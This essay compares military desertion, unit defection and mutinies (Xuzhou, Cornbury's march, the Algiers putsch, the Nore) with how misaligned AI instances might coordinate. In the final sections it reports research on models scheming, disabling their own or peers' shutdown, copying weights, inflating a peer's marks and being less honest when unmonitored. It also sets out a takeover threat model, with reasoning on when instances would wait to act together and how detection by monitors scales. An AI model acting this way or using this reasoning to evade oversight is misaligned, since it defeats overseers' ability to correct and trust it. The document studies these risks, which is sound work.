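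A deserter usually leaves the army's heavy weapons behind, while a unit can bring its artillery and the crews that know how to use it. A defecting unit also leaves a gap in the line, and the enemy knows in advance where the gap will be. In November 1948, two Nationalist generals took about three and a half divisions over to the Communists near the city of Xuzhou. Communist troops marched through the sector these divisions had guarded and surrounded a Nationalist army group beyond it. If the same number of men had slipped away over several months, the Nationalist command would have had time to fill the gap.

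A unit's defection also changes what other commanders expect, because everyone can see it and it suggests that a well-informed officer thinks the other side will win. The New Seventh Army surrendered within days of the 60th's defection, but it was also starving and had just failed to break out, so the defection was probably only part of the reason.

By one Chinese count, 1.88 million Nationalist troops changed sides, surrendered or accepted peaceful reorganisation during the war, including about 240 army divisions. The count doesn't separate defection from surrender. Many of these troops went over after the Communists crossed the Yangtze in 1949, when the Nationalists were already losing badly. Unit defections hastened the Nationalist defeat, but commanders were also responding to it.

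Individual desertion can still cost an army more soldiers in total than the defection of a single unit, as it probably did in Syria.

### How rulers guard against their own commanders

Rulers have long known that a general who can defend them can also overthrow them. Coup-proofing is the use of measures that make it hard for officers to turn troops against their ruler. Most of these measures also make unit defection harder, because they take away some of the advantages that command gives an officer.

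A commissar is a political officer who answers to the ruling party rather than to the military commander. In the Soviet army in 1941, commissars shared command and countersigned orders. A general who wanted to change sides would have had to win over his commissar or arrest him. If the two gave conflicting orders, soldiers could no longer be sure what their comrades would do. The system also slowed decisions and made officers cautious. Stalin gave commanders sole authority again in October 1942.

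Rulers also build parallel forces, such as a republican guard or an armed party militia, under separate commanders. Yemen's Republican Guard did not stop Ali Mohsen from leaving, but it kept Saleh in power for months afterwards. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), which covers 1960 to 2010, found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had forces outside the regular military's control, but that such forces did not clearly deter officers from trying. Attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers may resent the new rival or want to act before it grows strong. Rulers may also create such forces when they already fear a coup, which would account for some of the increase.

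Dividing commands limits how many troops any one officer can take with him. A ruler can also rotate his generals so that they don't build personal followings, forbid them to talk to one another except through the capital, and store a tank brigade's ammunition away from the brigade. If Chiang had moved Zeng to another post in 1946, the two division commanders might have been less willing to trust him. But these measures also weaken the contacts and trust that an army needs to fight well.

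Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines how coup-proofing affected Iraq's army in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Saddam Hussein at first promoted officers for loyalty, restricted realistic training and kept tight control from Baghdad, and his army performed poorly against a worse-equipped enemy. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these rules for part of his forces, which then won a series of offensives in 1988. Comparing the same army before and after the change is more persuasive than comparing different countries, but Iran's exhaustion and Iraq's heavy use of chemical weapons by 1988 may also help explain the victories. Pilster and Böhmelt's *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars* (2011) covers wars between 1967 and 1999 and also finds that armies did worse in battle when their governments did more coup-proofing than their opponents.

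Putting members of a loyal ethnic or religious group in key posts affects commanders' motives more directly. If the group expects revenge when the regime falls, its officers have little to gain from changing sides, and an enemy can't easily make them a believable offer. McLauchlin's article *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) argues that such favouritism keeps the favoured group loyal but gives everyone else a reason to leave. Both happened in Syria's army after 2011. The method therefore protects best against the defection of whole units, but it increases desertion by individuals.

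Chiang's government had taken similar precautions at Changchun. It put a division under a commander loyal to Chiang inside the 60th Army, and stationed the favoured New Seventh Army in the same city. Zeng overcame the first precaution by detaining the division's commander. The second may have made defection more likely, because the 60th's soldiers could see that the New Seventh got more food.

Most of this research measures coups or performance in battle, because defections by whole units are rarer and harder to count. A safeguard that stops a general from staging a coup might do little to stop one on a distant front from defecting with his troops, because no rival force is close enough to intervene.

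The Communists relied mainly on political officers to keep the former 60th Army on their side. It never changed sides again, even after heavy losses in Korea in early 1951, though by then the Nationalists held little besides Taiwan. Individual soldiers were less predictable. Of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners taken in the Korean War, about 14,000 went to Taiwan instead of returning home. Many had once served in Nationalist armies, but anti-Communist prisoners controlled large parts of the camps and forced some other prisoners to choose Taiwan.

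## Soldiers who act together without their officers or against them

Zeng Zesheng's whole army defected on his order in one night, but when other commanders tried to take their men with them, few followed. Soldiers and sailors have also rebelled together without an officer leading them. A commander's decision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collective disloyalty.

### Lord Cornbury's march

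William of Orange, the Dutch leader whom opponents of King James II had invited to England, landed in Devon on 5 November 1688 with 14,000 soldiers. According to the National Army Museum, a number of James's officers had already secretly agreed to bring their troops over to him. On 14 November Lord Cornbury, a young colonel of dragoons and the king's nephew by marriage, was the senior officer for a few hours at Salisbury, where the royal army was gathering, and he led three cavalry regiments west.

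Cornbury didn't tell the three regiments where they were really going. They rode through Blandford to Dorchester, stopped for an hour or two, and set out again towards William's outposts. Some officers became uneasy and asked for an explanation. Cornbury said he had orders to attack William's troops at Honiton that night. The officers kept questioning him, and finally asked to see the orders. He slipped away to William's lines, and most of the troops rode back to Salisbury.

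A detached party that suspected nothing had gone on to Honiton, where a much larger force was waiting. William's side offered a month's pay to anyone who joined, and most of the party accepted. They had little choice by then, so their acceptance is poor evidence of what they thought of James. The men who turned back had learned what was happening while they could still refuse.

According to the University of Nottingham's description of William's army records, Cornbury arrived on 16 November with all the officers of his own regiment and 100 dragoons. He could evidently persuade the officers he knew best, but unlike Zeng, he doesn't seem to have first won over the other commanders he needed. Secrecy protected him from informers, but it left him with a story that other officers could check.

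James's men on Salisbury Plain outnumbered William's two to one, but the desertion of several officers convinced him that he could not trust his army, and on 23 November he ordered a retreat towards London. The National Army Museum thinks he was probably wrong to distrust his troops, and the return of regiments from Cornbury's march supports that view. A failed attempt at unit defection can do much of the damage of a successful one if the ruler believes that the troops wanted to go.

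### The Algiers putsch

Early on 22 April 1961, a parachute regiment of the French Foreign Legion seized Algiers for a group of generals who wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Their leader, Maurice Challe, promised in a radio address, included in a chronology on the Marxists Internet Archive, that the army would not fail in its mission. The generals also needed the conscripts, who made up much of the French force in Algeria. Brazzoduro recounts in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie* that the generals offered the conscripts a shorter term of service.

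De Gaulle replied on 23 April in a broadcast speech. Wearing his uniform, he forbade every French citizen, and soldiers first of all, to carry out the rebels' orders. Radio Monte-Carlo, which listeners in Algeria could pick up, repeated the speech every hour. Portable transistor radios had gone on sale in France only five years earlier, but conscripts far from home now kept them constantly at hand. Privates often pooled their money for a set and left it on in the kitchen or wherever they gathered. They mostly wanted to hear music and news of their discharge.

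During the 1961 putsch in Algeria, most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks and ignored the generals' orders, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. People copied de Gaulle's speech against the putsch onto leaflets. Pilots flew more than half of the military's transport and fighter planes out of Algeria so that the rebels could not use them to invade France, and others pretended that their aircraft had broken down. The putsch collapsed within days.

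De Gaulle's information minister called the putsch's failure a "victory of transistors". Brazzoduro considers this an exaggeration, with good reason. Many generals had not openly taken a side, so Challe was short of senior officers as well as obedient privates. Staying in barracks is also much easier for a soldier than deserting, and easier to explain away if the other side wins.

The conscripts also had an order from the president, who outranked Challe. Cornbury's officers had likewise asked for proof that his instructions came from a superior. A general who changes sides relies on authority that his government gave him, and the government can publicly withdraw it if it can communicate with his troops.

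The formula shows why a broadcast might matter so much. In the example of a unit that crosses to the rebels, a mildly loyal soldier had a 30% chance of being caught by his own unit if he refused. Crossing was worth −19 to him and refusing was worth −23, so he went along. If enough of his comrades also refused, that chance would fall. Below about 26%, he would do better by refusing, and at 10%, refusing would be worth −1. A small change in what he expected of his comrades could therefore have reversed his decision.

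A conscript who hears the president's speech alone learns only what the president wants. If he hears it in a crowded kitchen, he also knows that everyone else there has heard it, and he can see how they react. A commander's order also tells a soldier more when he hears it with others than when he hears it alone.

Soldiers are therefore most likely to refuse a disloyal commander if they know what he is doing, can check it against another source, and expect others to refuse too. In Algeria, a radio could provide all three. On the road to Axminster, the officers could only question Cornbury and see that he had no orders to show them, but that was enough for most of the column to refuse. These conditions would not have helped the Chinese government much at Changchun, because its soldiers were starving and had little wish to stay with the side that was failing to feed them.

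### The fleets at Spithead and the Nore

The Royal Navy had not raised its seamen's general rates of pay since 1652, and by 1797 wartime inflation was reducing the value of wages that often came late. Early that year, crews in the Channel Fleet discussed their grievances and circulated letters setting out their demands. By 30 March the fleet's commander had petitions from 11 ships, but the Admiralty did not reply. When it ordered the fleet to sea in mid-April, the crews of 16 battleships at Spithead, an anchorage near Portsmouth, refused to go.

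According to *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action* (Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran, 2016), the crews then negotiated for a month through their own leaders, and not one ship broke away. By 15 May they had won their demands on pay and food, along with a royal pardon.

Seamen at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, had sent emissaries to Spithead and copied the mutineers' methods. On 12 May the crew of the flagship Sandwich demanded the keys to the magazine and pointed the forward guns towards the stern, where the officers were. Other crews followed, and 33 ships eventually joined. Each ship had a committee and sent two delegates to a council on the Sandwich, which elected Richard Parker president, probably because he had more education and experience than most. He and other delegates visited ships to hold meetings and encourage supporters.

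The mutineers had rejected their officers, but they still had men who were used to directing others. Petty officers, the senior seamen who ran much of the daily work, made up 12% of the crews at the Nore and 32% of those later indicted as ringleaders. Officers drew up the lists for prosecution and may have noticed prominent men first, so petty officers' true share of the ringleaders could be smaller. But the captain of the Standard said that the active mutineers were among the best of his crew, and a seaman recalled that the few who knew the secret in advance strongly influenced everyone else.

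These men began by recruiting in secret. On the Leopard, conspirators swore in their shipmates one at a time until they had about 150 or 160 and judged themselves the stronger party. If one man in a hundred had been willing to inform, the chance of approaching 150 without a report would have been 22%. Either informers were rarer than that, or the conspirators chose carefully or were lucky. Crews whose plans leaked early would not appear among the ships that mutinied.

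### How the crews watched one another

Once the conspirators held a ship, they made everybody take the oath, a few men at a time. Each seaman swore to be true to the delegates, to the death if necessary, and to report anyone who worked against the plan. The oath's main use was to implicate the man who took it. The leaders knew that an oath under threat was poor evidence of loyalty, but mutiny carried the death penalty, so a man who had only sworn the oath could hang if the mutiny failed. If it succeeded, he could expect a pardon along with everyone else, as at Spithead.

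He also had reason to fear his shipmates. Committees posted armed sentries and put ropes on the yardarms as makeshift gallows. They never hanged anyone for changing his mind, but they flogged and beat some of the men who opposed them. On the Monmouth, the mutineers flogged six loyalists, shaved their heads, put halters round their necks and paraded them past the fleet in a boat before sending them ashore.

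Because seamen monitored one another, the risk of being informed on now deterred loyalists instead of mutineers. A seaman who wanted to return the ship to its officers had to approach shipmates who had sworn to report him to the committee. Pfaff and colleagues find that committees with more active supporters punished loyalists more often, while those with few tended to leave them alone.

Fear was only part of why sailors joined the mutiny. William Gregory, whom the navy hanged as a ringleader, asked at his court martial how twelve armed committee men could have controlled a crew when six times as many officers had failed to. He had an interest in sharing the blame, but the mutiny did spread quickly, and Pfaff and colleagues accept that most of its early support was genuine. The committees needed force mainly later, when some crews wanted to stop.

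By then the mutiny had its own chain of command. A seaman who stayed loyal to the navy had to defy his committee, much as a loyal soldier in a defecting division has to defy his general. An agreement among equals can thus create new commanders, who face some of the same problems as the old ones.

### Why the Nore mutiny fell apart

The delegates at the Nore asked for more than the Spithead fleet had won, including shore leave, fairer shares of prize money and a say in the removal of abusive officers. The government refused. The men at the Nore would already receive the higher pay it had conceded to Spithead, so they were risking their lives for the remaining demands. The government's willingness to bargain may have done as much as better organisation to keep the Spithead fleet united.

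The government also offered a pardon to crews that returned to duty. This undermined the oath, because a seaman could now be safe even if the mutiny failed. The delegates knew about the offer and the Spithead settlement but hid them from the crews. Where crews found out anyway, the delegates suggested that the settlement was a fraud. FARC commanders later discredited the Colombian government's amnesty in much the same way.

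On 29 May the captain of the Clyde read the pardon to his crew. They cheered and sailed away under fire from other ships. The San Fiorenzo soon followed. Pfaff and colleagues call these departures defections, though the crews were returning to their lawful officers. Both ships had long-serving captains and relatively contented crews. On the Clyde 1.4% of the men had deserted, and on the San Fiorenzo 0.9%, compared with an average of 7.1% on the Nore ships. Trust among the men, and between them and their captains, made it easier to leave the wider mutiny. The other crews needed trust between ships, which was harder to build.

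The mutineers had made a mistake by leaving most of the officers on board, because loyal seamen could gather around them. A dozen ships from Admiral Duncan's squadron at Yarmouth joined from the end of May, but their crews were divided. The mutineers stopped more than a hundred merchant vessels on the Thames, which turned the public against them. The government cut off their supplies and removed the buoys that marked the channels out to sea. The council gave in on 15 June. The navy court-martialled and hanged more than two dozen men. After Duncan defeated the Dutch in October, the Crown pardoned those still awaiting trial.

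Logbooks and crew lists survive for all 33 ships, so Pfaff and colleagues could test which crews held out longest. Crews held out for 22 days on average. The researchers estimated how each of the following affected the rate at which ships left the mutiny.

| Change | Effect on the rate of leaving |
|---|---|
| An officer had read the pardon to the crew | 2.8 times as high |
| One more ship had already left | About 17% higher |
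| One more ship had left the day before | About 42% higher |
| Active mutineers were 10 percentage points more of the crew | About 47% lower |
| Irish seamen were 10 percentage points more of the crew | Almost twice as high |

The earlier departures look like Granovetter's thresholds working in reverse, since each ship that left made it easier for another to go. The pardon's effect remains after accounting for earlier departures. The Irish result contradicts the naval authorities' view that Irish seamen were especially rebellious. Crew size, the share of pressed men and the share of men who had served together before made no clear difference.

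These estimates are rough because they cover only 33 ships, and the result for active mutineers is not statistically significant by the usual standard in two of the three versions of the analysis. That result also relies on later indictments. Leading members of a crew that held out longer had more time to become notorious, so holding out may have led to some of the indictments. Officers may likewise have found it easiest to read the pardon on ships where the committee was already weak, as the Clyde's probably was. Pfaff and colleagues found no such pattern in the logs, but they would have needed very detailed entries to rule it out.

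### Mutinies in general

Studying only ships that mutinied can't show why mutinies begin, because any grievance they shared may have been just as common on ships that stayed obedient. Pfaff and Hechter make this criticism of earlier work in *The Genesis of Rebellion*. Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood (2015), in *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, compared Royal Navy ships that mutinied between 1740 and 1820 with ships that did not. They found that mutiny was most likely when the ordinary hardships of a seaman's life combined with unexpected ones particular to his ship. *Social Order and the Genesis of Rebellion*, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of the same project, ranks failures of governance as the largest single factor.

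Mutiny is still common in parts of Africa. In West and Central Africa, coup attempts fell from 69 in 1960–1989 to 46 in 1990–2019, while mutinies became much more frequent, according to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, because governments could once hide a one-day barracks revolt more easily than an attempt to seize the capital.

Some mutinies spread widely without a general to lead them. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, 2022) describes one that moved from city to city in Côte d'Ivoire in 2017. The paper finds that mutinies in Africa rarely turn into coups, but that a coup is more likely in the years after a mutiny. That could be because mutinies weaken governments, or because mutinies and coups both occur where soldiers are already badly treated.

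Mutineers usually want something from their own government. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* (Johnson, 2021) lists better pay and new military leaders as typical aims. During the Nore mutiny, a few radicals proposed taking the ships to France or Ireland but won no support. Even a crew that wanted to join the enemy would have needed someone to negotiate in secret, which is easier for a general than for a council of delegates from more than thirty ships.

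What soldiers do also depends on whether the regime's opponents use violence. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, find that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent campaigns. Counting all of these as "defection" can therefore hide the difference between a country where soldiers refuse to act and one where they leave to fight for the other side.

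Soldiers who refuse orders can endanger a state even if none of them joins its enemies. *Military Insubordination and International Coercion* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that mutiny makes a country more vulnerable to foreign coercion. A mutiny can weaken the armed forces and can also show a foreign government that they were already weak. The causation could partly run the other way, because soldiers who expect to fight a stronger enemy have more reason to mutiny.

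A foreign government is less able to exploit a weakness it doesn't know about. In June 1797, most of Admiral Duncan's squadron had joined the mutiny at the Nore, leaving him two ships to watch the Dutch fleet. By the usual account, he kept signalling to imaginary ships beyond the horizon, and the Dutch stayed in port.

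## Whether one AI instance is in the position of a lone deserter

A private who deserts can at least hope to get home. A single instance of a misaligned AI model has less to hope for if it acts alone. Some AI safety researchers think this could make such a model behave well for a long time and then misbehave in many places at once. Their argument has four steps:

1. An instance that acts alone can achieve little.
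2. People and other AI systems watch it and can stop it.
3. It doesn't know what the other instances will do.
4. A misaligned model would therefore mostly follow its instructions until many instances could act together.

In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano sets out a version of this argument. He imagines a future in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most computer code and do most of the work of monitoring one another. If one system misbehaves, the others oppose it or alert people, who correct it, so no system gains by trying. But if the systems could overpower people by acting together, an attempt makes sense for each of them if, and only if, the rest will join in.

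Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. It is an assurance problem with two stable outcomes. Either every system behaves because the others would crush a rebel, or they all rebel. A war that weakened human control, or a run of smaller failures that made a revolt look more likely to succeed, could push the systems from the first outcome to the second. Christiano calls his conclusions speculative and puts their likelihood in the tens of percent.

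In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He estimated about a 25% chance that a model would be a schemer if developers used the standard methods of the time to train it, and if it pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation and was somewhat more capable than people. This estimate is one philosopher's judgment and isn't based on measurement. Schemers are hard to detect because they pretend to be well-behaved when people test them.

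### What a lone instance could gain

In the soldier's formula, E was the value of a successful escape and C was how bad the punishment would be. Both are hard to estimate for an AI instance. Many instances run only for the length of one task and may place no value on continuing afterwards, in which case the threat of shutdown would not deter them. An instance that escaped its developer would also have no home to return to. A large model needs expensive computers that somebody owns and pays for, so the instance would still have to find somewhere to run.

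An instance may nevertheless have an aim beyond its own survival, and then E and C depend on whether that aim is achieved. Such an instance might accept its own shutdown if that helped other copies succeed, and the punishment that matters to it is one that stops all the copies.

Several experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown provide some evidence on whether models value their own continuation. But *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind traced much of this behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of finishing the task, and that it almost disappeared without such language. The models in those tests seem to have treated staying switched on as a means of finishing the task.

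Whether a lone instance can gain much depends on how ambitious its goals are. Carlsmith's examples involve paperclips, the field's usual stand-in for a pointless goal. A model with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, for all time, would wait even for a tiny chance of controlling the world's factories, because acting now would yield a dozen at most before its developers caught and changed it. If the goal were only to have at least one paperclip, the model could achieve it today and would have little reason to wait.

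The argument from isolation therefore applies mainly to models with large aims. Models with small aims would misbehave early and in small ways, and Christiano thinks such failures would be valuable evidence. But developers would then train the model to stop, and he worries that it might learn to misbehave only when it can do so on a large scale, instead of learning never to misbehave. He doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

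A lone instance can also help a later rebellion. Carlsmith imagines an AI model that leaves a flaw in some code so that a more capable successor can escape. The Syrian opposition tells a similar story about General Tlass, who supposedly helped the rebels from inside the army long before he left it. The instance needs only some reason to think its successor will want the help and use it well, and nobody else has to act at the same moment.

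### One detection, many copies

Suppose that a developer has a 1% chance of detecting any one attempt at misbehaviour. The soldier in the earlier example, who accepted a risk of up to 25%, would desert at that level of risk. But a model may have thousands of instances. If 100 instances each make one attempt independently, the risk accumulates as it does for a plotter who approaches 100 comrades, and the chance that the developer detects at least one attempt is 63%. With 1,000 attempts, it is almost certain that the developer will detect at least one.

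| Attempts | Each detected 0.1% of the time | Each detected 1% of the time | Each detected 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | almost certain |

A developer that catches one AI instance deserting learns something about every other instance of that model, because they all share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The developer can then withdraw or retrain every copy. An army learns little about its other soldiers from catching one deserter, and it could not replace a whole battalion because one man deserted.

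This means that a model with long-term aims has much to lose from a lone attempt. Suppose a successful lone attempt is worth 1 to those aims, and the prospect of joint action later is worth 1,000. With a 1% risk of detection, a lone attempt gains 0.99 on average but loses an average of 10 from the later prospect. The attempt is worth making only if the later prospect is worth less than 99.

That prospect is worth less to a model that is likely to be replaced first. Suppose joint action would be worth 10,000 and the model has a 10% chance of still being in use when it becomes possible, which gives the figure of 1,000. If the developer plans to replace the model next month and the chance falls to 0.5%, the prospect is worth only 50, and acting now is the better choice. A Syrian conscript who expected his discharge within weeks had good reason to wait, but a model near the end of its use has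 good reason to act soon, unless it expects its successor to share its aims. Carlsmith adds that a model might foresee a general AI uprising and still expect to gain nothing from it, because so many systems with different aims would by then be competing for power.

The copies also have to wait together. If 1,000 other instances are each about to make a careless attempt, the developer will almost certainly find out, and one instance can't prevent that by holding back. Restraint is therefore also an assurance problem, since each instance has reason to wait only if it expects the others to wait. A single careless attempt can be enough to alert the developer.

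The arithmetic assumes that detections are independent, which is doubtful for copies. A hundred instances that misbehave in the same way may all trip the same alarm or all fail to. In the extreme case, where 1% of kinds of misbehaviour always raise an alarm and the rest never do, a hundred identical attempts have the same 1% chance of detection as a single one. In a real deployment, the chance is probably between 1% and 63%. Instances work on different tasks in different surroundings, which should make their attempts differ and raise the chance of detection.

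Somebody also has to recognise what has been detected and act on it. Christiano expects AI systems to behave strangely well before anything catastrophic happens, but doubts that this would make people stop using them.

### Whether copies can predict one another

A soldier who wants to desert has to guess whether others want to as well, because asking them is dangerous. Copies of a model respond in much the same way to the same input, so an instance that is inclined to act has evidence that other copies in its position are inclined to act too. It gets this evidence without sending a message that an informer could report.

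The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects, which here means refusing to cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But suppose there is an 80% chance that the other player makes the same choice.

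Cooperating: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4

Defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

Cooperating is now worth more, and remains so as long as the chance of a matching choice is above about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, a player can consider what a choice reveals about the other player, while under causal decision theory, a player considers only what the choice causes, and one player's choice doesn't change the other's.

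Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models in this game. They told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and ran each setting ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven games out of ten at 80% similarity, but its cooperation rate fell to zero at higher scores.

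The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated because they expected to score more that way, and few mentioned the other player's welfare. Some treated the similarity score as the probability of a matching choice, as in the sums above. Three models cooperated in some games when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. The models may have taken the mention of similarity partly as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

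Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation became much harder to get with more than two players. One possible reason is that unanimity becomes less likely as the group grows. If each of 99 other instances has a 99% chance of making the same choice, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. A plan that needs every instance is therefore fragile even among near-copies, though one that needs only half of them would almost certainly have enough.

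Kundu and colleagues point out that exact copies rarely meet in practice, because a match requires the same model, instructions and surrounding software. This is true of agents working for different customers, but near-copies are normal inside a company that runs a thousand instances on similar jobs.

How alike AI systems are across the economy depends largely on cost. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model, and competitors will tend to imitate a training method that has already worked. Developers also use today's models to help build the next ones, which may pass on a hidden fault. On this view, nearly all advanced systems could turn out aligned, or nearly all misaligned, at about the same time. If nearly all were misaligned, there would be few well-behaved systems left to expose the others, which Christiano's peaceful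 outcome depends on them doing.

Several objections weaken this argument. Customers train models further for their own work, which may change the models' aims as well as their skills. People are also very similar to one another and still often fail to cooperate. Even perfect copies can be rivals if each instance wants a high mark for its own work, because they then have the same kind of aim but want different outcomes. They would face a collective-action problem as well as the assurance problem, since each would prefer the others to take the risk. Copies that all want the same change in the world would have no reason to free-ride.

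Which of these describes real models may depend on how developers train them. Instances that never interact in training get no reward for helping one another. But developers want instances that work in teams to help their teammates, and rewarding that help could teach an instance to accept a lower score so that another gets a higher one.

The best reply to the argument from shared dispositions is that each copy sees only its own task. One instance is checking invoices while another translates a manual, and neither knows what the other has just read. A thousand soldiers of identical character, posted to separate villages without radios, might all be willing to revolt together but have no way to agree on a night. Knowing that the others would act in the same situation is of little use to an instance that can't tell whether they are in it. It also can't easily tell whether an apparent opportunity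 is real or a test, and if one copy falls for a test, the developer learns how the others would have behaved.

Cooperation between models with different aims is harder still. Carlsmith considers a case in which one model plants the flaw and a successor with different aims exploits it. The first model helps because it expects the successor to advance its aims in return, but by the time the successor could do so, it would have no need to. The two might still cooperate if each could check the other's code for a binding promise, but he thinks this is too much to expect with neural networks like today's, which nobody can read in that way. The first might also simply predict that the second will keep its promise. Carlsmith finds many such scenarios speculative, but among the alternatives to the usual account of scheming, he worries most about coordination between AI systems and AI systems having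 similar motives by default.

### How much warning there might be

Kuran's account of the revolutions of 1989 applies to misaligned AI agents if they hide their aims and watch one another for signs that it is safe to stop hiding. In the basic version of a simulation from August 2026, 15% of a population of AI agents are secretly misaligned, and each reveals this once enough others have. For eight rounds, measurements of the agents' behaviour would show no misalignment. Then a small disturbance prompts the agents with the lowest thresholds to reveal themselves, others follow, and within a few rounds measured misalignment rises to 15%, although the number of misaligned agents has stayed the same throughout.

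The warning period runs from when 5% of the misaligned agents have revealed themselves to when 95% have. Two things shorten it.

The first is similarity. If ten misaligned agents have thresholds from 0 to 9, and each learns every morning what the others did the day before, one acts each day for ten days. If one had a threshold of 0 and the other nine had a threshold of 1, all ten would have acted by the second day. In the simulation, agents with identical thresholds change in a single step, so there is no warning period.

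The warning period is also shorter when agents can see one another's actions. If the ten agents with different thresholds learned of one another's actions every hour instead of every morning, the ten days would become ten hours. In the simulation, the warning period falls from around a hundred rounds to a handful as agents see more of what the others do, but it never quite reaches zero as long as their thresholds differ. This creates a trade-off for developers, because agents that can see one another's work also cooperate better on legitimate tasks and can check one another for mistakes. A monitor that detected each revelation as fast as the agents did could respond to the first one, without waiting for the average to change.

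A varied population is more likely to contain an agent with a threshold of zero, which starts without any prompting, and the warning period doesn't reflect this drawback. A population whose members all have a threshold of 50 will stay quiet until something from outside disturbs it.

The simulation's author says that no existing evidence supports its central premise, that AI agents hold hidden preferences and respond to signs that others are revealing theirs. The results follow from the assumptions, as they did in Granovetter's imaginary riot. There is evidence from single models that some behave differently when they think someone is watching, but it doesn't show that they respond to how many other agents have misbehaved.

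Waiting also takes skill, because a model has to conceal its aims and judge correctly when joint action would succeed. If models become good at misbehaving before they become good at concealment and timing, some will try too soon and fail, which will warn people. If they become good at concealment and timing first, the first serious attempt could succeed. Researchers disagree about which order is more likely. The similarity between copies doesn't settle the question, because if one copy lacks these skills, the others will too.

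Instances that had been behaving well may also go wrong together without any hidden plan. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a feature of a shared environment, such as a codebase that many agents work on, could cause every instance that encounters it to misbehave. Bad ideas could also spread from one agent to another, although he cites research that found this easy to limit at present.

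Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks AI developers underestimate them. These failures also weaken the fourth step of the argument from isolation. Evidence that a model has no lasting secret aims is good evidence that it isn't waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, but it doesn't rule out many instances misbehaving at once.

### AI instances as informers

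AI developers increasingly use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, somewhat as an army uses informers. This protects the developers only if the checking instance reports what it finds.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, raises doubts about that. The researchers gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as marking another AI agent's work or managing the server that held the other agent's weights. If the model did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down. The researchers did not ask the model to prevent this. It learned only that the other agent existed and how the two had got on in the past.

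All eight models in the study protected the other agent in some trials. They gave it better marks than it deserved, changed settings to prevent its shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. Some were also less honest when they didn't expect to be monitored. According to Kahn, who described an early version with seven models, in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent with which it had a good record. Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's weights in up to 97% of trials. These are among the most extreme results, and the behaviour was weaker, though still present, towards agents that had been uncooperative.

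Knowing of another agent also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if it were gone. If this result holds up, some instances value continuing more when they know of a peer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead told the user that it would not do a job that led to another agent's shutdown, called the shutdown unethical, and in some cases argued that the agent deserved an appeal. This is still disobedience, but it does far less harm to oversight than a false report, because the person in charge knows the check hasn't been done and can give it to someone else.

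The researchers don't know why the models did these things. Fortune (2026) quotes their suggestion of a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says he would expect this result, because models learn from human writing and humans tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks it more likely that "models are just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised the scenario as a test. Yujin Potter, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team had named an outcome and never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers.

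To address part of the complaint that the tests were artificial, the researchers ran some scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights there. The company and its shutdown policy were still invented, so a model that could recognize a staged scenario might have recognized these too.

A later replication with five of the models supports the main finding but casts doubt on solidarity as the explanation. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, though some rates differed considerably, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team also got different figures when they ran that model again, possibly because Google had changed it. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad report. The four models in that test protected the human about as much as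 they had protected the AI agent. Their behavior looks more like a general reluctance to get anyone dismissed than like soldiers' loyalty to their comrades.

In these experiments, the other agent had usually done poor work. A model that inflates a weak model's marks might still report one that was stealing data, just as a sergeant who overlooks dirty boots may still report a deserter. The experiments give a reason to distrust AI systems as judges when their verdict could end another system's use, but they provide much less evidence about whether an AI instance would keep quiet about a plot.

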